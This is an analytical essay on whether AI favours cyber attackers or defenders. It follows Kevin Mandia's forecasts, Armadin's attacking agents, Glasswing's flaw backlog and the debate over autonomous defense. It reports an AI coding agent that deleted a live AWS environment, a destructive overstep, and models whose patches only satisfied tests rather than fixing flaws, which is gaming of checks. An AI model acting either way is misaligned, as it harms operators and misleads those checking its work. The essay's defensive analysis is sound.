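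Mandia's own evidence came from Armadin, which he said had tested one of the 150 largest US companies and found a serious weakness in every application it examined, even though the company had a strong security team. This evidence covers only one unnamed client, and Armadin sells such tests. He also told CyberScoop that an AI agent inside a network could read the victim's manuals and documents faster than people can. This undercuts his earlier argument that defenders benefit from knowing their networks better than attackers do, because an intruder could quickly acquire much of that knowledge.

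Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, disputes that attack speed is a new problem. Writing as MalwareTech (2026), he points out in *Machine Speed is a lie* that malware was spreading by itself in 1988 and again in 2017, and argues that established defenses can stop even the fastest attacks without AI. He is right that defenders have long faced attacks too fast for people to follow. But WannaCry repeated one fixed procedure everywhere, so one kill switch could halt most of it. An AI agent that changes its approach when something fails would have no such switch, although well-separated networks and strong login checks would still obstruct it.

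### Finding flaws and fixing them

Anthropic's Project Glasswing has produced the best public figures on the gap between finding software flaws and fixing them. Since April 2026, it has given companies and open-source projects access to Anthropic's Mythos model to find flaws in important software. This is close to what Google wanted in 2024, which was for defenders to have a better model than attackers.

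*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that by 2 November Anthropic had counted 37,966 findings and listed 7,349 of them in a public ledger. Without duplicates and withdrawn reports, 5,276 remained. Anthropic had marked 217 of these as fixed, had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers, and had yet to report 193. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck, who did this analysis, also calculated in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings but only 15 fixes since early September.

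The number of fixes is certainly higher than 217. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, noted that the ledger covers only the open-source flaws that Anthropic reports itself. It omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. Garrity found 442 published vulnerabilities that credited Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger.

Even so, people are the bottleneck. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that the company had found more than 29,000 possible flaws by October but had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Alert triage has the same problem, with suspicious events to review instead of possible flaws.

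Anthropic responded by letting maintainers request scans and sort the results themselves. This moves the work to people who are often volunteers, and who have to spend time on false reports as well as real ones. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. He judged that 19 of the first 34 were not vulnerabilities and six were minor, and nine were still undecided.

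AI could also write the fixes, but not yet reliably in mid-2026. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had models from OpenAI and Anthropic repair six serious and complex flaws under varied conditions. They counted a fix as successful only if it blocked every known way of exploiting the flaw and did not wrongly change how the program worked. Few fixes met that standard. The models often blocked only some of the known exploits or added a check that satisfied the tests without fixing the underlying cause. Results from six difficult flaws are weak evidence of how well models handle routine repairs, and both companies have since released stronger models.

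A backlog of unfixed flaws hurts defenders only if attackers find the same ones. Garrity's figures suggest that they could, since the number of duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months. He had also warned that others would find the same flaws while reports waited. However, attackers had exploited only 2 of the 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the total across all software had passed 100,000 by mid-November, and that the share attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4%. Because the total doubled, that steady share still means about 1,400 exploited flaws, up from fewer than 700 the year before. Attackers don't use most of the flaws AI finds, but defenders have to pick out about twice as many dangerous ones from a total that has also doubled.

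### Attacks and detection in practice

In August 2026 Unit 42, the threat intelligence arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, said that AI had shifted the balance toward attackers. Kapko (2026), in *Unit 42 warns AI has shifted balance of power*, reported that Unit 42 was investigating an intrusion in which an attacker used AI agents to exploit 50 applications, along with other weaknesses, in under ten hours. Sam Rubin, a senior vice president at Unit 42, estimated that this would have taken at least ten days before AI. His colleague Sherrod DeGrippo said that attackers were using AI in every stage of an attack, but "piece by piece", and that fully agentic attacks were "not far" off.

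That is one case and one expert's estimate, from a company that sells protection. But it fits Mandia's forecast, and there were other signs of strain that autumn. *Cyberattack responders are booked up as agentic AI attacks surge* (Hogg, 2026) described a weekend in November when companies hit by AI-enabled attacks were calling for help and incident-response firms were at capacity.

Google argues that defenders have the advantage. In his July article, deSouza, chief operating officer of Google Cloud, wrote that attackers start by probing from outside, while a defender can know where every asset is, how each application behaves and who is responsible for it. He said this information was until recently spread across separate tools, and that AI can now combine it. Mandia made the same point about defenders' knowledge in 2023, and deSouza adds a reason why AI should make that knowledge more useful.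 His account also implies that defenders had not been using much of what they knew.

DeSouza's evidence is weaker than the argument. He wrote that Morgan Stanley, a Google customer, had cut its threat detection time by 99.9%, from 45 minutes to 90 seconds or less. Going from 45 minutes to 90 seconds is a reduction of about 97%, and a 99.9% reduction would bring the time below three seconds.

He also said that the time between the first and second stages of an attack had fallen from eight hours to 22 seconds, and attributed the drop to AI agents. The figure comes from Mandiant, which explained it differently. According to *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), criminals who break in and then pass the access to another group now install that group's tools in advance, a form of closer cooperation that need not involve AI.

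Kutscher did not consider 2025 the year in which breaches were "the direct result of AI", and he wrote that basic human and systemic failures still caused the vast majority of successful intrusions. His account is the best evidence against claims that AI had already changed everything, but his figures predate the models that alarmed Unit 42.

Mandiant's other measures for 2025 were mixed. The median dwell time rose to 14 days from 11 in 2024, though it was still shorter than the figure Mandia cited in 2023. Mandiant attributed the rise largely to intruders who hid for long periods in devices at the edge of a network, such as routers, which ordinary security tools don't monitor. Victims found the first evidence of an intrusion themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43%. Neither figure is strong evidence about AI, because a few more spies who stay hidden for long periods can raise the median even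 while defenders get better at catching other intruders.

### Reversal or a longer horizon

Mandia's answers from 2024 and 2026 are compatible if the first was about the long run. CRN's reporter took it that way, writing that Mandia believed AI would "end up" a bigger asset to defenders. But Mandia gave no date and did not warn that attackers might lead first. The benefits he listed, such as faster training, were also available immediately. He seems to have changed his mind about the near term and kept his long-term view. In 2026 he was optimistic "a few years out" if defenders could use their own offensive AI to train autonomous defenses.

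The technology had changed too. In 2024 people mostly used generative AI as an assistant, which helps defenders because they have novices to train and data to search. Agents that act on their own suit attackers better at first, because attackers lose little if an agent breaks something, while a defender's agent could shut down the wrong server and cause the disruption it was meant to prevent.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) helps explain how both answers could be right. Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favors attackers, nine that it favors defenders and 48 other claims about the nature of cyber conflict. He considered how AI might change each one and listed 44 expected effects, some favoring attackers and some favoring defenders. He did not add the effects up, concluded that there was no single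 answer and called his assessments preliminary. Mandia's 2024 view relies on one of the defenders' advantages Lohn listed, that they can observe their own networks. Mandia's 2026 view is that AI is eroding another, that attacks take time.

Mandia's commercial interests changed along with his views. When he told CRN that AI would help defenders more, he had just joined the board of Expel, which sells monitoring. When he predicted a perfect storm, he was selling simulated attacks. Other founders have made similar forecasts. Alspach (2026), in *AI Could Give Defenders The 'Permanent Advantage' Within 18 Months*, reported in November that Galina Antova, who runs the autonomous-defense start-up Kai, thinks attackers lead now but defenders could gain a lasting advantage in 12 to 18 months. Founders who sell defenses benefit from predicting danger now and safety soon, so their agreement is weak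 evidence. The evidence from 2026 supports the first half of Mandia's forecast better than the second. His "year or two" ends between March 2027 and March 2028.

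## From assisted analysts to autonomous defense (2025–2026)

In early 2025, Mandia's case for AI in defense was still mainly about labor. In his RSA Conference keynote that April, he expected tariffs and economic uncertainty to make chief executives cut costs. He said "the AI race is on" for security teams that have to do more with less, ITPro reported in *RSAC Conference day three* (2025).

By December Mandia was arguing that people are too slow, a problem that hiring more of them doesn't solve. "You can't have a human in the loop," he told The Wall Street Journal, "or it's going to be too slow." In 2024 he had thought organizations were not ready to transfer such risk to machines. Berrey (2025) quoted the December remark in *Speed Is a Trap* to attack it.

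### Armadin's founding and funding

Between those two interviews, Mandia returned to running a company. SiliconANGLE's *Kevin Mandia's Armadin raises record $189.9M to develop AI-driven cyberattack simulation software* (2026) dates Armadin's founding to 2024. It quietly debuted in late 2025 with $24 million in seed money, according to SecurityWeek's *Kevin Mandia's Armadin Launches With $190 Million in Funding*. His co-founders are Travis Lanham, who runs technology; Evan Peña, who runs offensive security; and David Slater, the chief architect.

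Armadin (2026) announced its full launch on 10 March 2026 and said it had raised $189.9 million in its seed and Series A rounds, which it called a record for a cybersecurity company at that stage. The venture firm Accel led the investment. Other backers included Google Ventures, In-Q-Tel, which invests on behalf of US intelligence agencies, and Ballistic Ventures, where Mandia is a general partner.

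In the announcement, Mandia said that "defense must become autonomous" and that nobody could expect to win with "a human in the loop for every defense decision". This claim is weaker than the one he made in December, because it allows people to make some of the decisions.

### What Armadin sells

Armadin's software acts as a red team. In *Leading Armadin's Series A*, Li writes for Accel, an investor, that it keeps an up-to-date map of a client's systems and their connections. AI agents then attack web applications, internal networks and internet-facing machines, adjusting after each attempt. Kleiner Perkins, another investor, adds in *Armadin* (2026) that the agents link confirmed weaknesses into complete attack paths and recommend fixes.

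Suppose a client's public website has a flaw that lets a visitor read one configuration file. The file contains a password, the password also works on an internal server, and that server can reach the customer database. An ordinary scanner might list the website flaw as minor and miss the reused password. An agent that reaches the database proves that the combination is dangerous. The client's staff can then break the path at the easiest point, perhaps by changing the password the same day and repairing the website later. Afterward the agent tries again, to check the repair and look for a way around it.

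People also do this work, but slowly and rarely. Mandia said on the Shawn Ryan Show in August 2026 that AI needs five to ten minutes to attack a custom application, a job that would take two experts five days, according to Shortform's *#328 Kevin Mandia* (2026). If those are eight-hour days, the AI is 240 to 480 times faster. He also said that it can pursue 100,000 lines of attack at once and find many ways in, while human testers usually find one. These figures come from a seller, and Armadin's announcement included no test comparing its agents with a human team on the same network.

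Neither the launch announcement nor the Kleiner Perkins account describes a product that detects intruders and shuts them out, though investors described Armadin as if it already defended its clients. Li credits it with "continuous, automated protection" and writes that defenses with a human in the loop are no longer enough. But Armadin itself keeps humans in the loop; according to Kleiner Perkins, an expert human red team oversees its agents for precision and safety. The partnership in Palo Alto Networks' *Unit 42 Expands Frontier AI Defense with Armadin Partnership* (2026) is also for testing, in this case of clients' internet-facing systems. Unit 42 therefore had a business interest in AI-driven attacks when it warned in August that AI had shifted the balance toward attackers.

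### How attacks would train a defense

Mandia regards the attacking agents as a step toward autonomous defense. He explained why in *AI Hackers Are Here; Cybersecurity Legend Kevin Mandia Is Building the Answer* (2026), a February episode of the podcast American Optimist, whose host, Joe Lonsdale, runs 8VC, an investor in Armadin. He said that a football team that practices against Tom Brady in his prime gets very good at defense, and that a defensive system would likewise improve by facing the best attacking system its owners could build.

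He did not go into technical detail, but the data would be useful because an attacking agent can record what it did, on which machine and at what second. Engineers can compare that record with the client's sensor reports to see which steps the defense missed. FireEye could have tested its triage filter this way with its human red team. With agents that attack every day, a company could repeat the test continuously and train its defense on what it missed.

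The method has two weaknesses. A defense that practices against one attacker may learn that attacker's habits and miss new combinations of techniques, like those FireEye faced in 2020. The second weakness, which matters more for autonomy, is that simulated attacks contain little information about harmless activity that resembles an attack, such as an administrator copying a database at midnight before a deadline. A system that acts without approval has to tell the two apart, so it would need long experience of each client's normal work, which a red team does not supply.

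Mandia said on the podcast that a defense able to stop the most modern attacks with no human in the loop was "years away", and then predicted one in two or three years. Three weeks later, Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity Thought Bubble* (2026) quoted him as expecting AI agents to run both attack and defense in five years, "with not a lot of humans in either loop". His dates therefore range from 2028 to 2031. Given these forecasts, the launch slogan describes a goal, and people have to make many of the decisions until it is reached.

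In August, according to Shortform's summary, Mandia still expected attackers to lead for one to two years and defenders to gain in the long run. This time he stressed using AI to test and repair software before release, which would help defenders without requiring a machine to decide whether to shut something down.

### How fast a defense has to be

Mandia's reason for removing people is that defenders have less and less time to stop an intruder. He told Lonsdale that a defender ten minutes behind a human intruder could still prevent the damage. He said an AI agent would work about a thousand times faster, so defenders would have to cut the delay to microseconds.

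"Microseconds" is an exaggeration for attacks that language models direct. In his MalwareTech article, Hutchins puts the speed of leading models at 30 to 400 tokens a second. Even at the top speed, one token takes 2,500 microseconds, and choosing the next step in an attack takes many tokens.

Measured attacks are slower still. Hutchins cites figures from the security company CrowdStrike on breakout time, the time an intruder takes to move from the first foothold to another machine or to higher privileges. For criminal intrusions it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. A person on duty can interrupt the average attack if they notice it and have the authority to act, but nobody can read an alert and approve a response in 27 seconds.

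Authority is often the scarcer of the two. Hutchins points out that in many organizations the SOC can declare an incident but cannot isolate machines or lock accounts without consulting other departments, which can take days. If the response takes 30 minutes, the average intruder gets away even if triage is instant. So a company that buys an AI analyst without changing its approval process may gain very little.

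Some delays would remain even without human approval. At the 2025 RSA Conference, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, said that privacy laws force companies to strip personal information from up to 78% of raw security data before analysis. He estimated that this takes 7 to 12 minutes, which is a quarter to two-fifths of the average breakout time.

Hutchins accepts that defenders must act immediately but doubts that they need generative AI to do it. Some alerts, such as those for software stealing passwords from a computer's memory, are rarely false. He recommends that these alerts automatically disconnect the machine from the network and lock the user's account, because a machine can always be reconnected but a ransomware attack can't be undone. Nearly all security software for laptops and servers can already respond this way.

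Fixed detection rules work best when a single event is nearly conclusive evidence of an intrusion. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password and uses ordinary administrative tools may never trigger such a rule, so defenders have to combine many weak clues. An AI agent could help with this, though Hutchins thinks a defender's agent has a harder job here than an attacker's. An attacking agent usually gets immediate feedback on whether a step worked. A defending agent has to work out where the intruder is, what they have taken and whether the response removed them, all while keeping the business running.

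Hutchins also called AI-against-AI defense "entirely unproven" because so few attackers were using AI agents. To show that the agents were weak, he cited a test in which the UK's AI Security Institute set Anthropic's Mythos Preview against a simulated company network. The model took over the whole network in only three of ten attempts, even though the network had no defenders and the institute had made it vulnerable on purpose. That result was a low estimate of the model's ability when Hutchins cited it in September, because its success rate was still rising with the amount of computing it could use. Since then, stronger models have come out, and there have been reports of real attacks by AI agents.

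### Wrongful shutdowns and accountability

A fast defense can also do damage. Chris Inglis, the first US national cyber director and a former deputy director of the National Security Agency, warned in Axios against removing people completely from the review of agents' actions. Defenders need to know who was responsible for a decision and why it was made. As an example of the danger, Axios cited a Financial Times report that an AI coding agent had taken part of Amazon Web Services offline for 13 hours in December 2025, after concluding that the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". That agent was not used for defense, but an autonomous defender would need the same permission to make large changes to a working system.

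Berrey, whose firm advises companies on how to divide work between people and AI, adds that 99% accuracy is less impressive than it sounds. In the earlier example of a SOC that receives 10,000 alerts a day, 10 of them real, an agent that wrongly acts on 1% of the harmless alerts would make about 100 needless interventions a day. Even if it caught all 10 attacks, only about 9% of its interventions would be justified.

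Berrey would let machines take reversible actions, such as blocking an address or isolating one laptop, and leave shutting down platforms or deleting data to people. Hutchins makes a similar distinction. It is a sensible starting point, but a reversible action can have irreversible effects. Staff can reconnect a hospital workstation in a minute, though perhaps not before a doctor needs it. Locking an account can also stop every program that logs in with it, and Hutchins notes that companies often leave stolen passwords in use because they fear this. The agent therefore has to determine what a computer or account is for, which was already one of the harder tasks for human analysts.

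Mandia and Inglis disagree less than their remarks suggest. A person can be responsible for a machine's decision without approving it at the time. The head of security could decide in advance which actions the system may take and on which machines, and staff could review its log afterward. This would partly meet Inglis's demand for review while letting the system act in seconds. However, it cannot stop a bad decision before it takes effect, so it suits only decisions whose worst outcome the organization can tolerate.

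### When to act without asking

A simple calculation shows where that limit lies. Let *p* be the probability that an alert is a real attack, *H* the harm that immediate action avoids, and *C* the cost of interrupting work for nothing. Acting at once is worthwhile if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

In a hypothetical case, *p* is 0.2 and *H* is $500,000. Needlessly isolating a laptop costs $20,000, and needlessly stopping a factory costs $1 million.

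| Action | Expected harm avoided | Expected cost of a mistake | Acting pays if *p* is above | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate the laptop | $100,000 | $16,000 | 3.8% | Act at once |
| Stop the factory | $100,000 | $800,000 | 66.7% | Ask a person |

The evidence is the same in both rows, and the alert is probably false. It still justifies isolating the laptop, because isolating it by mistake would do little harm. The decisions would be the same at the 9% from the previous example.

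These figures assume that all the harm happens while the system waits for an answer. If a person can respond quickly and judge correctly, immediate action prevents much less harm. Suppose the attacker has only a 10% chance of doing the damage during the wait. The expected benefit of isolating the laptop at once falls to $10,000, less than the $16,000 cost, so the system should ask first. Isolating it immediately is worthwhile only if that chance is above 16%. Mandia's argument about speed applies here because faster attackers raise that chance and make more automatic actions worthwhile. But even if the attacker were certain to do the damage during the wait, the expected benefit of stopping the factory would be only $100,000, which is too little to justify stopping it on this evidence.

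The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. If the system estimates 20% when the true probability is 2%, isolating the laptop loses money on average. An agent that mistakes a routine software update for an attack might also isolate 50 laptops within a minute, which at $20,000 each would cost as much as stopping the factory. An intruder who understood the system could trigger this deliberately. Capping how many machines the agent may isolate without approval would limit the damage in either case.

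### Autonomous defense in practice

Others also wanted to take people out of the loop. Google had sold its earlier tools as assistants, but at the RSA Conference in March 2026 the company's Francis deSouza said that a human in the loop was, for many defensive processes, "just too slow when you have an agentic attack". IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026) reports that Emma Smith, security chief at the telecom company Vodafone, also thought human approval was not a long-term solution for large operations. Her view deserves some weight because Vodafone has to deal with the interruptions. Witts (2026), in *Humans Can't Keep Up With AI Agents And Shouldn't Try*, described a wider view among speakers at the conference that people become a bottleneck if they supervise every action.

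Some of the figures behind this consensus seem to conflict. theCUBE (2026) summarizes deSouza as saying that attackers' dwell times had shrunk from 48 hours to an average of 25 minutes, but Google's own Mandiant put the median dwell time for 2025 at 14 days. The two figures cannot measure the same thing, and the shorter one may describe how quickly intruders reach their goal. The difference matters to a buyer because removing the approval step does not help detect an intruder who stays hidden for two weeks.

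Deployed systems commonly isolate machines automatically by fixed rules, as Hutchins describes. AI has also helped stop at least one attack. The Wall Street Journal opinion article *AI Can Help Defend Against Cyberattacks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had used AI to detect and stop the espionage campaign run through its coding agent, though the article conceded that the attackers had been faster. But an AI company is in an unusually easy position, because it can cut off an attacker by closing an account, with no risk of stopping a victim's factory.

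There seems to be no published error rate for AI agents that contain attacks on their own in working companies. The nearest figure comes from Bono's trial, in which an agent sorted 93 suspicious emails without a mistake. That result is still compatible with an error rate of about 3%, and the agent only labeled emails. To judge whether an autonomous defense is worth having, a buyer would need to know how often it interrupts harmless work, what those interruptions cost, and how many attacks it stops that a person would have caught too late.

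Human experts were still in demand in late 2026. At Black Hat, a large security conference in August, the start-up Dropzone AI announced an agent that searches for hidden intruders, and its head of product argued that no human team could launch a thousand investigations at once. But Intellyx's *Finding big money for AI and a smaller world for security* (2026) concluded from the same event that AI automation was "still not replacing professional security expertise". Three months later, incident-response firms were at capacity, according to Hogg. Isolating a machine stops an intruder from using it, but someone still has to find out how the intruder got in and what else they reached.
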